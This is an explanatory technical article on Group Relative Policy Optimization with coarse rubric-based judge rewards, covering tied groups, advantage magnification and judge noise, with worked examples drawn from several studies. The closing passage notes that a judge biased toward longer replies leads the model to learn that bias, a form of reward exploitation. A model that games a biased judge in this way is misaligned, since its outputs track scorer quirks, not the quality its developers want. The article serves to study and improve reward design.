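# Coarse rubric scores in GRPO: ties, magnified noise and their remedies

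## How does a rubric score become a training signal in GRPO?

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for training language models. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, a scorer outside the model gives each one a number, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make responses like the high-scoring ones more probable. In GRPO, the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each counts as good or bad only relative to the others in that group. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 for training on mathematics problems, and developers have since applied it well beyond mathematics.

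A short program can score answers to mathematics problems. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with GRPO by checking its final answers against known solutions, and its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. No such program exists for medical advice or essays, so developers often have a second language model, the judge, score responses against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good response should meet. The judge typically returns yes/no verdicts or a whole number on a short scale, such as 1 to 5. These scores are coarse, meaning that they take few distinct values. Several responses to a prompt can therefore easily get the same score, and those with different scores may be only one step apart.

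### One training step

A training step begins with the model generating a group of responses to the same prompt. The responses differ because the software picks each token (a word or a piece of one) at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns. The developer chooses the group's size, G, which is commonly 8 or 16. The judge then scores each response, and the software combines the verdicts on that response into a single number, the reward.

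Next comes the advantage, which measures how far a response's reward lies from the average of its group. For response *i* with reward $r_i$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward of the group, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards (their typical distance from the mean), and $\varepsilon$ is a very small constant. A response above the group mean has a positive advantage and a response below it a negative one.

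GRPO descends from Proximal Policy Optimization, which trains a separate network to predict the reward and compares each response with that prediction. GRPO drops the extra network and uses the group mean instead. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often needs far more responses per prompt, because the advantage depends entirely on how a response compares with others in its group.

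The last part of the step updates the model's parameters. Every token in a response is assigned that response's advantage, so a sound diagnosis and a dangerous dose in the same reply get the same number. The update makes tokens from responses with positive advantages more probable in their context and tokens from responses with negative advantages less probable, with larger changes for advantages further from zero. GRPO also limits how far the update can move a token's probability from its value at sampling time, and some developers add a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. That penalty is off by default in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a widely available implementation, according to its documentation. The loop then repeats with new prompts and the updated model.

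Implementations differ in two details of the formula. The first is the constant $\varepsilon$, which prevents division by zero when all rewards in a group are equal. It is tiny, with a default of 0.000001 in ModelScope's *trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage module*. The second is the standard deviation. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses the population version, which averages the squared distances from the mean over all G responses. Other code uses the sample version, the default in PyTorch, which divides their sum by G − 1 instead. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention, group size and the diversity of the rewards among the things that affect the advantage estimate. For a group of eight, the sample version makes every advantage about 6 per cent smaller. Since the factor is the same for every group of that size, it acts much like a slightly lower learning rate, and the convention matters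 mainly when comparing published numbers.

### Checklists and single marks

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide a judgment. A holistic rubric gives one overall verdict. An analytic rubric gives a separate score for each of several dimensions, such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric breaks quality into yes/no propositions, so the judge decides only whether a response satisfies each one, not how well. Most of the trouble with coarse rewards comes from holistic and atomic rubrics.

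Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave each training prompt its own checklist of criteria. In the version they call explicit aggregation, the judge checks every criterion separately and the reward is the weighted share that the response satisfies:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $k$ is the number of criteria, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. The weight is 1.0 for Essential criteria, 0.7 for Important ones, 0.3 for Optional ones and 0.8 for Pitfalls. A response earns a Pitfall's weight by avoiding a common mistake.

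One of their medical prompts asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The checklist has two Essential criteria (apply the right formula, recommend about 150 milliequivalents), three Important ones, one Optional and one Pitfall, for a total weight of 5.2. A response that meets everything except one Important criterion scores 4.5/5.2, or 0.87, whichever of the three it misses. A response that misses only an Essential criterion scores 0.81. So does one that misses an Important and the Optional criterion, because their weights, 0.7 and 0.3, add up to the Essential weight of 1.0. The seven yes/no verdicts have 128 possible combinations, but these weights produce only 34 different rewards.

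The other common source of coarse rewards is the Likert score, a single whole-number rating on a short ordered scale. Gunjal and colleagues used it in two ways. In their baseline, the judge sees the prompt and the response and gives a mark from 1 to 10. In what they call implicit aggregation, the judge also sees the checklist and decides how to weigh the criteria, but still gives one mark from 1 to 10. In both cases the software rescales the mark to between 0 and 1, which leaves ten possible rewards.

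### Which reward trained the better model

Gunjal and colleagues compared these rewards by training the same model on each. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba with about seven billion parameters. It wrote sixteen responses per prompt, and gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did the judging. There were about 20,000 medical prompts and about as many science prompts. Two larger OpenAI models, o3-mini and GPT-4o, wrote the checklists with a reference answer in view. For the test, the medical models answered 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a set of health prompts with clinicians' own marking criteria, and the science models answered GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These are the scores in the 2025 preprint:

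| Reward used in training | HealthBench (1,000 questions) | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| No training (Qwen2.5-7B as released) | 0.082 | 0.303 ± 0.029 |
| Plain Likert mark | 0.249 | 0.341 ± 0.010 |
| Likert mark, judge sees a reference answer | 0.316 | 0.378 ± 0.035 |
| Weighted sum, one generic checklist for all prompts | 0.247 | 0.349 ± 0.037 |
| Weighted sum, checklists by o3-mini | 0.256 | 0.333 ± 0.050 |
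| Weighted sum, checklists by GPT-4o | 0.298 | 0.303 ± 0.020 |
| Likert mark guided by checklist, by o3-mini | 0.311 | 0.386 ± 0.041 |
| Likert mark guided by checklist, by GPT-4o | 0.319 | 0.366 ± 0.019 |

The mark guided by a checklist beat the plain mark on both tests, by relative margins of up to 28 per cent on HealthBench and 13 per cent on GPQA-Diamond. It also beat the weighted sum, which is more surprising because the weighted sum can usually take more distinct values. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to the sum's fixed weights, since a judge that balances the criteria afresh for each prompt can do better than a formula that treats every Important item alike. A separate set of runs loosely supports this explanation. With the checklist-guided mark, removing the category labels from the checklists raised the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8 per cent, so the categories were not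 adding much.

The size of these gains is uncertain. The ± figures come from repeating the evaluation four times and don't measure how much a second training run would differ. On GPQA-Diamond, the best checklist-guided model's lead over the plain Likert reward (0.045) is hardly larger than that model's own spread (0.041). The checklists also carry information from the reference answers, which the plain Likert judge was not given. A judge given the reference answer but no checklist did nearly as well, so part of the advantage over the plain Likert reward probably comes from the reference answer and not the checklist format. The later conference version of *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports gains over plain Likert rewards of up to 31 per cent on HealthBench, similar to the earlier version, and up to 7 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, about half the earlier gain.

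The benefit of the checklist-guided mark also depends on the judge. When Gunjal and colleagues used other judges for the medical training, it helped most with the smallest, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model (26.7 per cent against 22.0 for the plain mark). With the fourteen-billion-parameter judge, the two were nearly equal, at 25.0 and 24.9.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of coarseness, because the rewards differ in what the judge sees and how it reaches a verdict as well as in how many values they can take. A model can also reach a high final score even if much of the signal was wasted during training.

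### An ordinary group

Suppose that the judge marks eight responses to one prompt on a five-point scale and gives them 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The mean is 3.75. The squared distances from it add up to 7.5, so the population standard deviation is the square root of 7.5/8, or 0.97. Dividing each distance by 0.97 gives the advantages:

| Score | Number of responses | Score minus mean | Advantage |
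|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −1.75 | −1.81 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.75 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 3 | +0.25 | +0.26 |
| 5 | 2 | +1.25 | +1.29 |

The update pushes hardest against the one weak response, fairly hard towards the two best, and only slightly towards the three that scored 4. The eight advantages add up to zero. The effect of a 4 depends on the rest of the group. Here it leads to a slight push upwards because the group mean is just below 4, but in a stronger group the same response would be below average and pushed down.

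Now suppose that a stricter judge takes one point off every response, so that the scores run 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4. The mean falls by one point as well, every distance from the mean stays as it was, and so do the advantages. Multiplying all scores by a positive number changes nothing either, because the distances and the standard deviation grow by the same factor, which cancels in the division. In general, if every reward $r$ becomes $ar + b$ with $a$ greater than zero, then

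$$\frac{(a r_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The cancellation is exact only without $\varepsilon$, but next to a standard deviation of 0.97 a constant of one millionth makes no practical difference.

Liu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) relied on this property when they chose a scoring scale in *RECURSE*. They trained a judge with groups of eight, used a copy of the same model to rate each piece of the judge's reasoning from 0 to 4, and noted that the numeric range did not matter. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, rescaling Likert marks to between 0 and 1 likewise has no effect on the advantages. Neither does dividing a checklist score by the total weight, since all responses to a prompt share the same checklist and hence the same divisor. A judge that is uniformly harsh or lenient towards all the responses to a prompt also leaves the advantages unchanged. Standard GRPO therefore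 assigns the same advantages to a group of mostly poor responses as to a group of mostly good ones if the gaps between the scores are the same.

Advantages depend largely on the order of the scores, but also on the relative sizes of the gaps between them, so Liu and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that optimization "relies strictly on within-prompt rollout rankings" (a rollout is a sampled response). Squaring the eight scores in the table gives 4, 9, 9, 16, 16, 16, 25 and 25, which keeps their order but widens the gaps at the top relative to those at the bottom. The advantage of the weakest response then moves from −1.81 to −1.56, and that of the two best rises from +1.29 to +1.42. The level of the scores and their unit of measurement do not affect the advantages.

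When a group's scores spread over four of the five marks, they differ enough for the formula to work well. But coarse scales also produce groups on which it works badly. All eight responses may receive a 4, so the scores don't differ, or seven may receive a 4 and one a 5, so only one score differs from the rest, by the smallest amount the scale allows.

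## How often do responses tie, and what is lost when they do?

When all eight responses to a prompt receive the same reward, the group mean equals that reward, so the advantage formula divides zero by $\varepsilon$ and gives every response an advantage of zero. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a method for drawing more varied solutions out of a model during training, leaves out the constant and sets the advantages to zero in this case. These rewards therefore neither encourage nor discourage the responses, whether all eight are perfect or all eight fail.

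The effect on the update follows from the quantity that GRPO maximizes. For one prompt, Hu and colleagues write it as

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of response *i* under the current model divided by its probability when it was sampled, and the clip function keeps that ratio close to 1. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures the drift from the reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the weight of that penalty. In a tied group every $A_i$ is zero, so every term of the sum is zero whatever the ratios are. Changing the parameters can't change the sum, so its gradient is zero. Because training uses the gradient to update the parameters, the rewards of a tied group have no influence on the model.

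The penalty does not depend on the advantage, so when $\beta$ is above zero, a tied group still pulls the model back towards the reference copy. This pull carries no information about which response was better. Often $\beta$ is set to zero, as in Hu and colleagues' runs, which removes the pull too.

A tied group takes as much compute as any other, since the model must write eight responses and the judge must score them all. The training step still goes ahead because it combines many prompts, but the tied groups don't contribute to it.

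### Partial ties

Suppose that eight responses earn 0.8 six times, 0.6 once and 0 once. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation 0.263, which gives these advantages:

| Reward | Number of responses | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | +0.47 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.28 |
| 0 | 1 | −2.56 |

This group does produce an update, which mostly pushes away from the worst response. But the six responses at 0.8 all get +0.47, so the update favours them equally, even if one is clearly the best of the group and another contains an error that no criterion covers. A partial tie therefore hides the differences among the tied responses but keeps the rest of the signal.

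Two measures distinguish these situations. The tie rate is the share of response pairs within a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. Eight responses form 28 pairs, and the six at 0.8 form 15 of them, so this group has a tie rate of 15/28, or 54 per cent. The tied-group rate is the share of groups in which every response has the same reward, so this group doesn't count towards it. Some papers instead report the complement of the tied-group rate, which is the share of prompts whose rewards vary within the group. The phrase "half the responses tie" is therefore ambiguous unless the writer specifies the measure.

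### The probability of a tie

Assume that the responses to a prompt receive their scores independently, and that each has probability $p(v)$ of getting the score $v$. The chance that all G of them get one particular score is $p(v)^G$. A group cannot tie at two scores at once, so the chances for the different scores simply add up:

$$P(\text{tied group}) = \sum_{v} p(v)^G$$

The expected tie rate concerns pairs of responses, so it is the same sum with an exponent of 2 and does not depend on group size.

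If a judge used each of five marks equally often, one pair of responses in five would tie, but only one group of eight in 78,125 would tie completely. A five-point scale therefore produces few tied groups unless the scores concentrate on one mark. If each response has a 90 per cent chance of getting the top mark, all eight get it with probability $0.9^8$, or 43 per cent, and ties on other marks add almost nothing. Another 38 per cent of groups contain seven top marks and one lower mark, so fewer than one group in five has more variety than that. Doubling the group to sixteen lowers the tied-group rate from 43 to 19 per cent, but requires generating and scoring twice as many responses. The tie rate between pairs stays just above 80 per cent.

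Checklists spread the scores out more, up to a point. Suppose a response passes each of ten independent criteria 97 per cent of the time. It passes all ten with probability $0.97^{10}$, or 74 per cent, and all eight responses in a group do so with probability $0.97^{80}$, or 8.7 per cent. However, about 60 per cent of pairs tie if the criteria have equal weights. All eight responses also get the same result on any single criterion in 78 per cent of groups, so on average nearly eight of the ten criteria don't distinguish between the responses.

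Real criteria are also correlated. A response that gets the diagnosis right, for example, is more likely to get the treatment right. In the extreme case, a response that passes one criterion passes all ten, so the checklist works like a single criterion and 78 per cent of groups tie. The tie rate for actual checklists presumably lies between 8.7 and 78 per cent, but it can't be worked out from the average pass rate alone.

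Differences between prompts also raise the tie rate. Suppose the model always gets the top mark on half of the prompts and gets it 80 per cent of the time on the other half. The average is again 90 per cent, but groups from the first half always tie and groups from the second half tie 17 per cent of the time, so the overall tie rate is 58 per cent rather than 43. An estimate based on an average pass rate will usually be too low for this reason.

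### Two ways for a checklist to tie

Two responses tie on a checklist when the judge gives them identical verdicts or when different verdicts add up to the same total. The sodium bicarbonate checklist from *Rubrics as Rewards* allows both kinds of tie.

Which kind of tie is more common depends on how good the model is. If each response has an independent 50 per cent chance of passing each of the seven criteria, 4.4 per cent of pairs tie, and the verdicts differ in more than four-fifths of those ties. If the chance is 90 per cent, 28 per cent of pairs tie, and nine in ten of those ties come from identical verdicts, mostly because both responses passed every criterion.

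Giving the criteria slightly different weights can break ties between responses whose verdicts differ. Responses with the same verdicts tie under any weights, so separating them requires new information from a new criterion, a graded verdict or a direct comparison. The figures above are calculated for one checklist and assume independence, but they agree with RACE, a project on improving checklists, which traced most ties to saturation.

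### Measured rates

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, counted tied groups while training search agents, models that answer a question by searching the web over several rounds. They trained three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 model, with eight attempts per question and 32 questions in each of 60 steps, or about 1,900 groups per model. The basic reward measured word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1, with −1 for an answer in the wrong format. Although this reward can take many values, between 41 and 48 per cent of the groups tied, nearly always because all eight answers were fully right or all eight earned no credit.

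They then added rubric scores for the quality of the search itself. The judge compared pairs of attempts under two general criteria, such as how precisely the agent phrased its queries, and each attempt's record of wins, ties and losses became a score that entered the reward with a weight of one tenth. The count covers the same groups twice, first on the basic reward and then on the combined one. The figures are percentages of all groups:

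| Model | All tied groups | All answers correct | All answers wrong | Same partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 44.5 → 30.4 | 26.9 → 22.2 | 14.7 → 6.0 | 2.9 → 2.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.7 → 23.4 | 23.5 → 16.2 | 14.3 → 5.6 | 2.9 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 48.0 → 32.5 | 30.1 → 23.9 | 14.3 → 6.6 | 3.5 → 2.0 |

The rubric scores thus separated 32 to 42 per cent of the groups that the basic reward had left tied. They separated 54 to 61 per cent of the all-wrong groups but only 18 to 31 per cent of the all-correct ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to the way another language model had derived the criteria, mostly by contrasting successful attempts with failed ones. Some groups may have stayed tied even though their responses differed in quality, because the software discarded a criterion's scores whenever they varied too little within a group and had no criteria to apply early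 in training.

The count doesn't show whether the better responses get the higher rewards, only whether rewards differ. When a group ties on the basic reward, only the rubric scores separate its responses. If the software then divides by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, the rubric's weight of one tenth cancels out, and a judge's mild preference affects the model as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

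Hu and colleagues provide indirect evidence of how often responses tie in mathematics. Alongside their own method, they ran DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards tied groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and groups of six responses, DAPO had to generate an average of 3.05 batches to fill one. More than half of the groups probably tied, since two batches would usually have been enough if fewer than half had.

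The most extreme rate comes from a study of code. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, took Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model, and first fine-tuned it on worked solutions, for anything from 1.0 to 5.8 passes over the data. Each version then went through 400 steps of GRPO with groups of eight, and a program earned a reward only if it passed every test. With just two possible rewards, the sum for the probability of a tied group shrinks to

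$$P(\text{tied group}) = p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The version with the most fine-tuning began GRPO with a success rate of 18.7 per cent, for which the formula gives 19 per cent tied groups. By step 200 its success rate had dropped to 2.0 per cent, and the formula gives 85 per cent. The halfway mark, at which every second group ties, lies at a success rate of 8.3 per cent for groups of eight and 4.2 per cent for groups of sixteen.

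Aphale and Liu estimated the share of those groups rather than counting them. They put an average success rate into a formula meant for a single prompt, and the average came from 40 test problems in one training run, not from the training prompts. If success rates vary from prompt to prompt, the true share at the same average would be higher than their estimate.

Their results also leave some doubt about how much the ties explain. Models with more fine-tuning did do worse under GRPO. The best share of test problems solved within ten attempts, averaged over three runs, fell from 0.81 for the model with the least fine-tuning to 0.48 for the one with the most. But a tied group does not itself change the model, so ties explain a model that stops improving more easily than one whose success rate falls from 8.5 to 2.0 per cent between steps 50 and 200. Aphale and Liu suggest that leftover momentum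 in the optimizer and weight decay, which routinely shrinks the parameters, caused the fall. Even with 85 per cent of groups tied, the share of problems the model solved within ten attempts recovered from 0.18 at step 200 to 0.33 at step 400, so it may still have learned something from the other groups.

Aphale and Liu also tried a KL penalty, which acts even on tied groups, but it did not help. The best ten-attempt score of the most fine-tuned version was 0.46 with the penalty and 0.53 without it, though they tested only one strength ($\beta = 0.01$) in a single run.

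Unlike the rewards described so far, those in *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) included a judge's marks on single responses. The researchers found these marks almost useless for telling responses apart. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to write plans for computer programs, which a second, fixed model turned into code. Half of the reward depended on whether the code passed its tests. The other half was a quality score for the plan, multiplied by how much the plan raised the second model's success rate. In most runs, a reward model they had trained for the purpose gave the quality score. In one comparison, they replaced it with a general-purpose Qwen model of the same size as the planner, prompted with the same rubric.

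This judge gave full marks to 573 of 600 plans, or 95.5 per cent. A coarse scale did not cause these ties, since the judge could give any of 101 scores, from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.1. If each plan in a group of eight independently had a 95.5 per cent chance of full marks, all eight would get them in 69 per cent of groups. Total rewards could still differ within those groups because of the tests and the plan's measured benefit, but the quality score contributed nothing to the differences.

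The model trained with the prompted judge solved 51.5 per cent of the problems on four programming benchmarks, compared with 54.9 per cent when the trained reward model was used and 52.3 per cent when the only reward was for passing the tests. Adding the saturated judge was therefore no better than having no judge, though the gap is too small to show that it was worse. The trained reward model's 3.4-point lead cannot all be attributed to the judge's saturation. That model had learned from sets of good and deliberately flawed reasoning about the same problem, so it probably ranked plans more accurately as well as more finely. Han and colleagues blame both poor calibration and saturation.

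These rates range from under a quarter of groups to a calculated 85 per cent, mostly because the task, the model's success rate and the group size differ. Rates also change during training. In ConRub-Med, a project that trained a model with medical rubrics, exact ties rose from 2.80 to 7.73 per cent over three passes through the data. The formula predicts a rising rate when a model improves against a fixed checklist and its scores cluster at the top. The rate also depends on how the judge gives its verdicts, so a rate measured with yes/no criteria does not apply to graded ones.

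### When a tie is a loss

Responses of equal quality should tie. If eight answers state the same correct dose with the same warnings, each should get an advantage of zero, and any reward that separates them trains the model on accidental differences in wording or quirks of the judge. A high tied-group rate may mean that the rubric has become too coarse to detect differences in quality, or that the model has already learned what it can from the prompt.

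Groups in binary tasks can also tie because every response is wrong. At a success rate of 2 per cent, most groups of eight contain no success, although the model can produce one. These groups lack a good response to learn from. A judge that makes finer distinctions helps there only if some failures come closer to success than others, as the ARBOR criteria assume.

*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a training method for mathematics and science problems, gives direct evidence that responses can differ in quality even when every answer in a group is correct. Three experts compared 200 pairs of correct solutions, one from a model rewarded only for final answers and one from a model whose reward also covered the quality of the reasoning. They preferred the second in 70.5 per cent of pairs. A reward for the final answer alone would have given both solutions the same score.

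Using those differences in training changed the style of the solutions more than their accuracy. In the second stage of SCOPE-RL training, a judge labelled every step of each correct solution as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error, and the reward favoured solutions with a high share of useful steps. On one of the two training sets, average accuracy rose from 65.9 to 66.4 per cent and solutions became 16 per cent shorter. On the other, accuracy rose by 2.4 points and solutions became 4 per cent shorter. The ties among correct solutions had therefore held accuracy back slightly on the first set and more on the second, and had left solutions longer on both, which matters to developers who pay for the length of answers.

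It can also be worth distinguishing between correct answers that are equally good. Hu and colleagues gave a bonus to correct solutions that differed from earlier correct ones, and added it after the division by the standard deviation so that it reached tied groups too. With this bonus alone, the share of problems that the model solved at least once in sixteen attempts rose from 66.4 to 70.6 per cent across six mathematics benchmarks. The bonus applied to all groups, so the gain does not measure the loss from ties. It does suggest that identical top marks can hide variety as well as differences in quality, and that a model may lose that variety if the reward is not designed to preserve it.

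Separating tied responses can lower accuracy when the scores that separate them are poor. In the ARBOR experiments, Liu and colleagues added a checklist-guided score, modelled on *Rubrics as Rewards*, to the basic reward. The largest model's average accuracy was 60.8 per cent with the basic reward alone, 56.7 per cent with the added score and 62.8 per cent with their own criteria. In SCOPE-RL, average accuracy fell to 64.0 per cent when a single overall score for each correct solution replaced the step-by-step labels. This was below the 65.9 per cent that the model had reached before any attempt to rank its correct answers.

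## What happens when scores differ by only one step?

Suppose the judge gives seven responses a 4 and the eighth a 5. The mean is 4.125, so the 5 is 0.875 above it and each 4 is 0.125 below it. Dividing by the population standard deviation, 0.33, gives the 5 an advantage of +2.65 and each 4 an advantage of −0.38. In the group whose scores ranged from 2 to 5, a response with a 5 got an advantage of only +1.29, although it scored at least two points higher than three of the others.

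If the other seven responses had scored 1 instead of 4, the advantages would have been exactly the same. To see why, let $k$ of the G responses score higher than the rest by a step of size $d$. The mean then lies $kd/G$ above the lower score, so each high response is $d(G-k)/G$ above the mean and each low one is $dk/G$ below it. Averaging the squared distances gives

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{G}\left[k\left(\frac{d(G-k)}{G}\right)^2 + (G-k)\left(\frac{dk}{G}\right)^2\right] = \frac{d^2\,k(G-k)}{G^2}$$

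so the standard deviation is $\sigma = d\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. The step $d$ multiplies both the distances and the standard deviation, so it cancels in the division:

$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}$$

Only the share of responses at each score matters, as *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) also notes. For groups of eight, the formulas give these values:

| Responses with the higher score | Standard deviation, in steps | Advantage of each higher response | Advantage of each lower response |
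|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 0.48 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |

Seven 5s and one 4 give the same advantages as the first row with the signs reversed, so the lone 4 gets −2.65. Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives a lone high response +2.47 and each of the others −0.35. The constant $\varepsilon$ is too small to prevent these large advantages. If it is one millionth, it would halve the lone response's advantage only if the step were about three millionths.

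The largest advantage a response can get in a group of eight is 2.65, and a one-step difference in score can be enough to produce it. In a group of sixteen, the maximum is 3.87. Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the average squared advantage equal to 1 in every group whose scores differ, whether by one step or by the whole scale. The paper on Pref-GRPO, a method that compares responses in pairs, calls this magnification of small differences "illusory advantage".

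### When is the magnification a problem?

With right-or-wrong rewards, the only step is between failure and success, and it deserves a strong signal. The standard deviation of a mixed group of eight is then between 0.33 and 0.50, so dividing by it treats all such groups nearly alike. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* that, for 0/1 rewards, the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation of a mixed group ranges from 0.33 (one response ahead by one mark) to 2 (four 1s and four 5s), a factor of 6. On a scale from 1 to 10, the factor is nearly 14. Dividing by the standard deviation removes these differences in spread, although they may reflect real differences in quality. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of two groups, one with rewards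 of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, that end up with similar advantages.

Li and colleagues encountered this problem when they trained models to recommend films in reply to requests on Reddit. One of their rewards for a recommended film was the share of users answering the request who had also named it. If 40 users had answered and only one had named the film, its reward was 1/40. When the other seven lists earned nothing at that position, the film received the same advantage as it would have if all 40 users had named it.

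In one run with this reward, a three-billion-parameter Llama model drifted far from its reference copy, with the KL divergence rising from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But a two-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained with an added control on the length of its lists, did about as well with the fractional reward as with a 0/1 reward. Li and colleagues conclude that the magnification is a worst case rather than a typical outcome.

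### How far does such a group move the model?

A large advantage for one response does not mean a large update from the whole group. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the update for right-or-wrong rewards exactly. Let $s_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of response *i*, which is the direction in which the parameters must change to make that response more probable. Let $\bar{s}_{+}$ be the average of these directions over the $k$ correct responses and $\bar{s}_{-}$ the average over the incorrect ones. One prompt then contributes

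$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i s_i = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,\big(\bar{s}_{+} - \bar{s}_{-}\big)$$

The proof starts from the advantages of the $k$ correct responses, which are each $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. The advantages of the incorrect responses add up to $-\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. Dividing by $G$ gives the factor in front of the bracket. For 0/1 rewards, this factor equals the group's standard deviation, so Bay and Yearick call the result the group-standard-deviation identity. It covers the first update after sampling and leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

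The same algebra works for any two scores, with the standard deviation divided by the step as the factor. This factor is 0.33 for seven 4s and one 5, and also for seven 1s and one 5. It is 0.50 for an even split, so a group with one odd response gets about two-thirds of the weight of an evenly split group, however small the step. With only one high-scoring response, the direction of the update is also less reliable, because that response alone determines $\bar{s}_{+}$. Its length, layout and phrasing all enter the update, whereas such peculiarities partly average out across four high-scoring responses.

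Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, the formula predicts that 44 per cent of groups tie, and drawing eight of the recorded attempts at random gives 43 per cent. With groups of 64, the predicted rate is still 17 per cent. About 11 per cent of the problems had a recorded solve rate of exactly 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick count these as tied at any group size, though more attempts might produce a rare success or failure.

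Dividing by the standard deviation gives more influence to very hard and very easy problems, where most answers in a group get the same score. In the limit of large groups, problems with a solve rate below 10 or above 90 per cent supply 24.7 per cent of the total update on Big-Math, compared with 13.9 per cent without the division. The effect is much smaller with groups of eight, because many groups from these problems tie and contribute nothing to the update. In a simulated training run with groups of that size, the share was 17.0 per cent with the division and 14.3 per cent without it.

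That simulation had 6,000 prompts with starting solve rates drawn from Big-Math, and ran for 150 steps. The average solve rate of the hardest quarter rose to 0.99 with the division and to 0.88 without it. A strong push from a rare success can therefore help when the scorer is always right. However, each simulated prompt was a single adjustable probability. There was no language model, so progress on one problem could not affect another, and there were no scoring errors. Bay and Yearick report a very close match between predicted and observed ties ($R^2 = 0.999$), which is expected because the simulation draws its outcomes independently, as the formula assumes.

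*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that even with an automatic check of the final answer, the only correct answer in a group gets the same large advantage whether the model reasoned soundly or reached it by chance. Using a judge adds scoring errors to this problem.

### A lone high score may be an error

A simple model of a judge's mark has three parts: the true quality $q_i$ of the response, a random error $e_i$, and rounding to the nearest mark on the scale:

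$$r_i = \text{round}(q_i + e_i)$$

Suppose all eight responses have a true quality of 4.2 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.23 marks. Each response then has about a 10 per cent chance of getting a 5, and nearly all the others get a 4. As a result, 43 per cent of groups tie, the same share as when each response has a 90 per cent chance of a top mark. In the other 57 per cent, the advantages are pure noise, since the responses are equally good. In 38 per cent of all groups, exactly one response gets a 5, which gives it an advantage of +2.65.

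Noise gives more groups a false signal when the true quality is close to a rounding boundary. With the same errors and a true quality of 4.0, rounding removes most of the noise, and 21 per cent of groups carry a false signal. At 4.5, each response is equally likely to score 4 or 5, and 99 per cent of groups carry a false signal.

If the scoring errors are unrelated to what the responses contain, each of the eight responses is equally likely to get the higher score. The resulting gradient errors then cancel on average over many groups. But a single training step covers too few prompts for them to cancel, so each update becomes less accurate. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, derives a minimum for the error in a prompt's gradient estimate under this kind of normalization. All else being equal, this minimum is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards,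 so halving their standard deviation quadruples the minimum.

Errors that favour some feature of the text do not cancel out. If the judge gives an undeserved 5 more often to longer replies, the model learns to write longer replies. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, even a slight preference produces a full-sized update.

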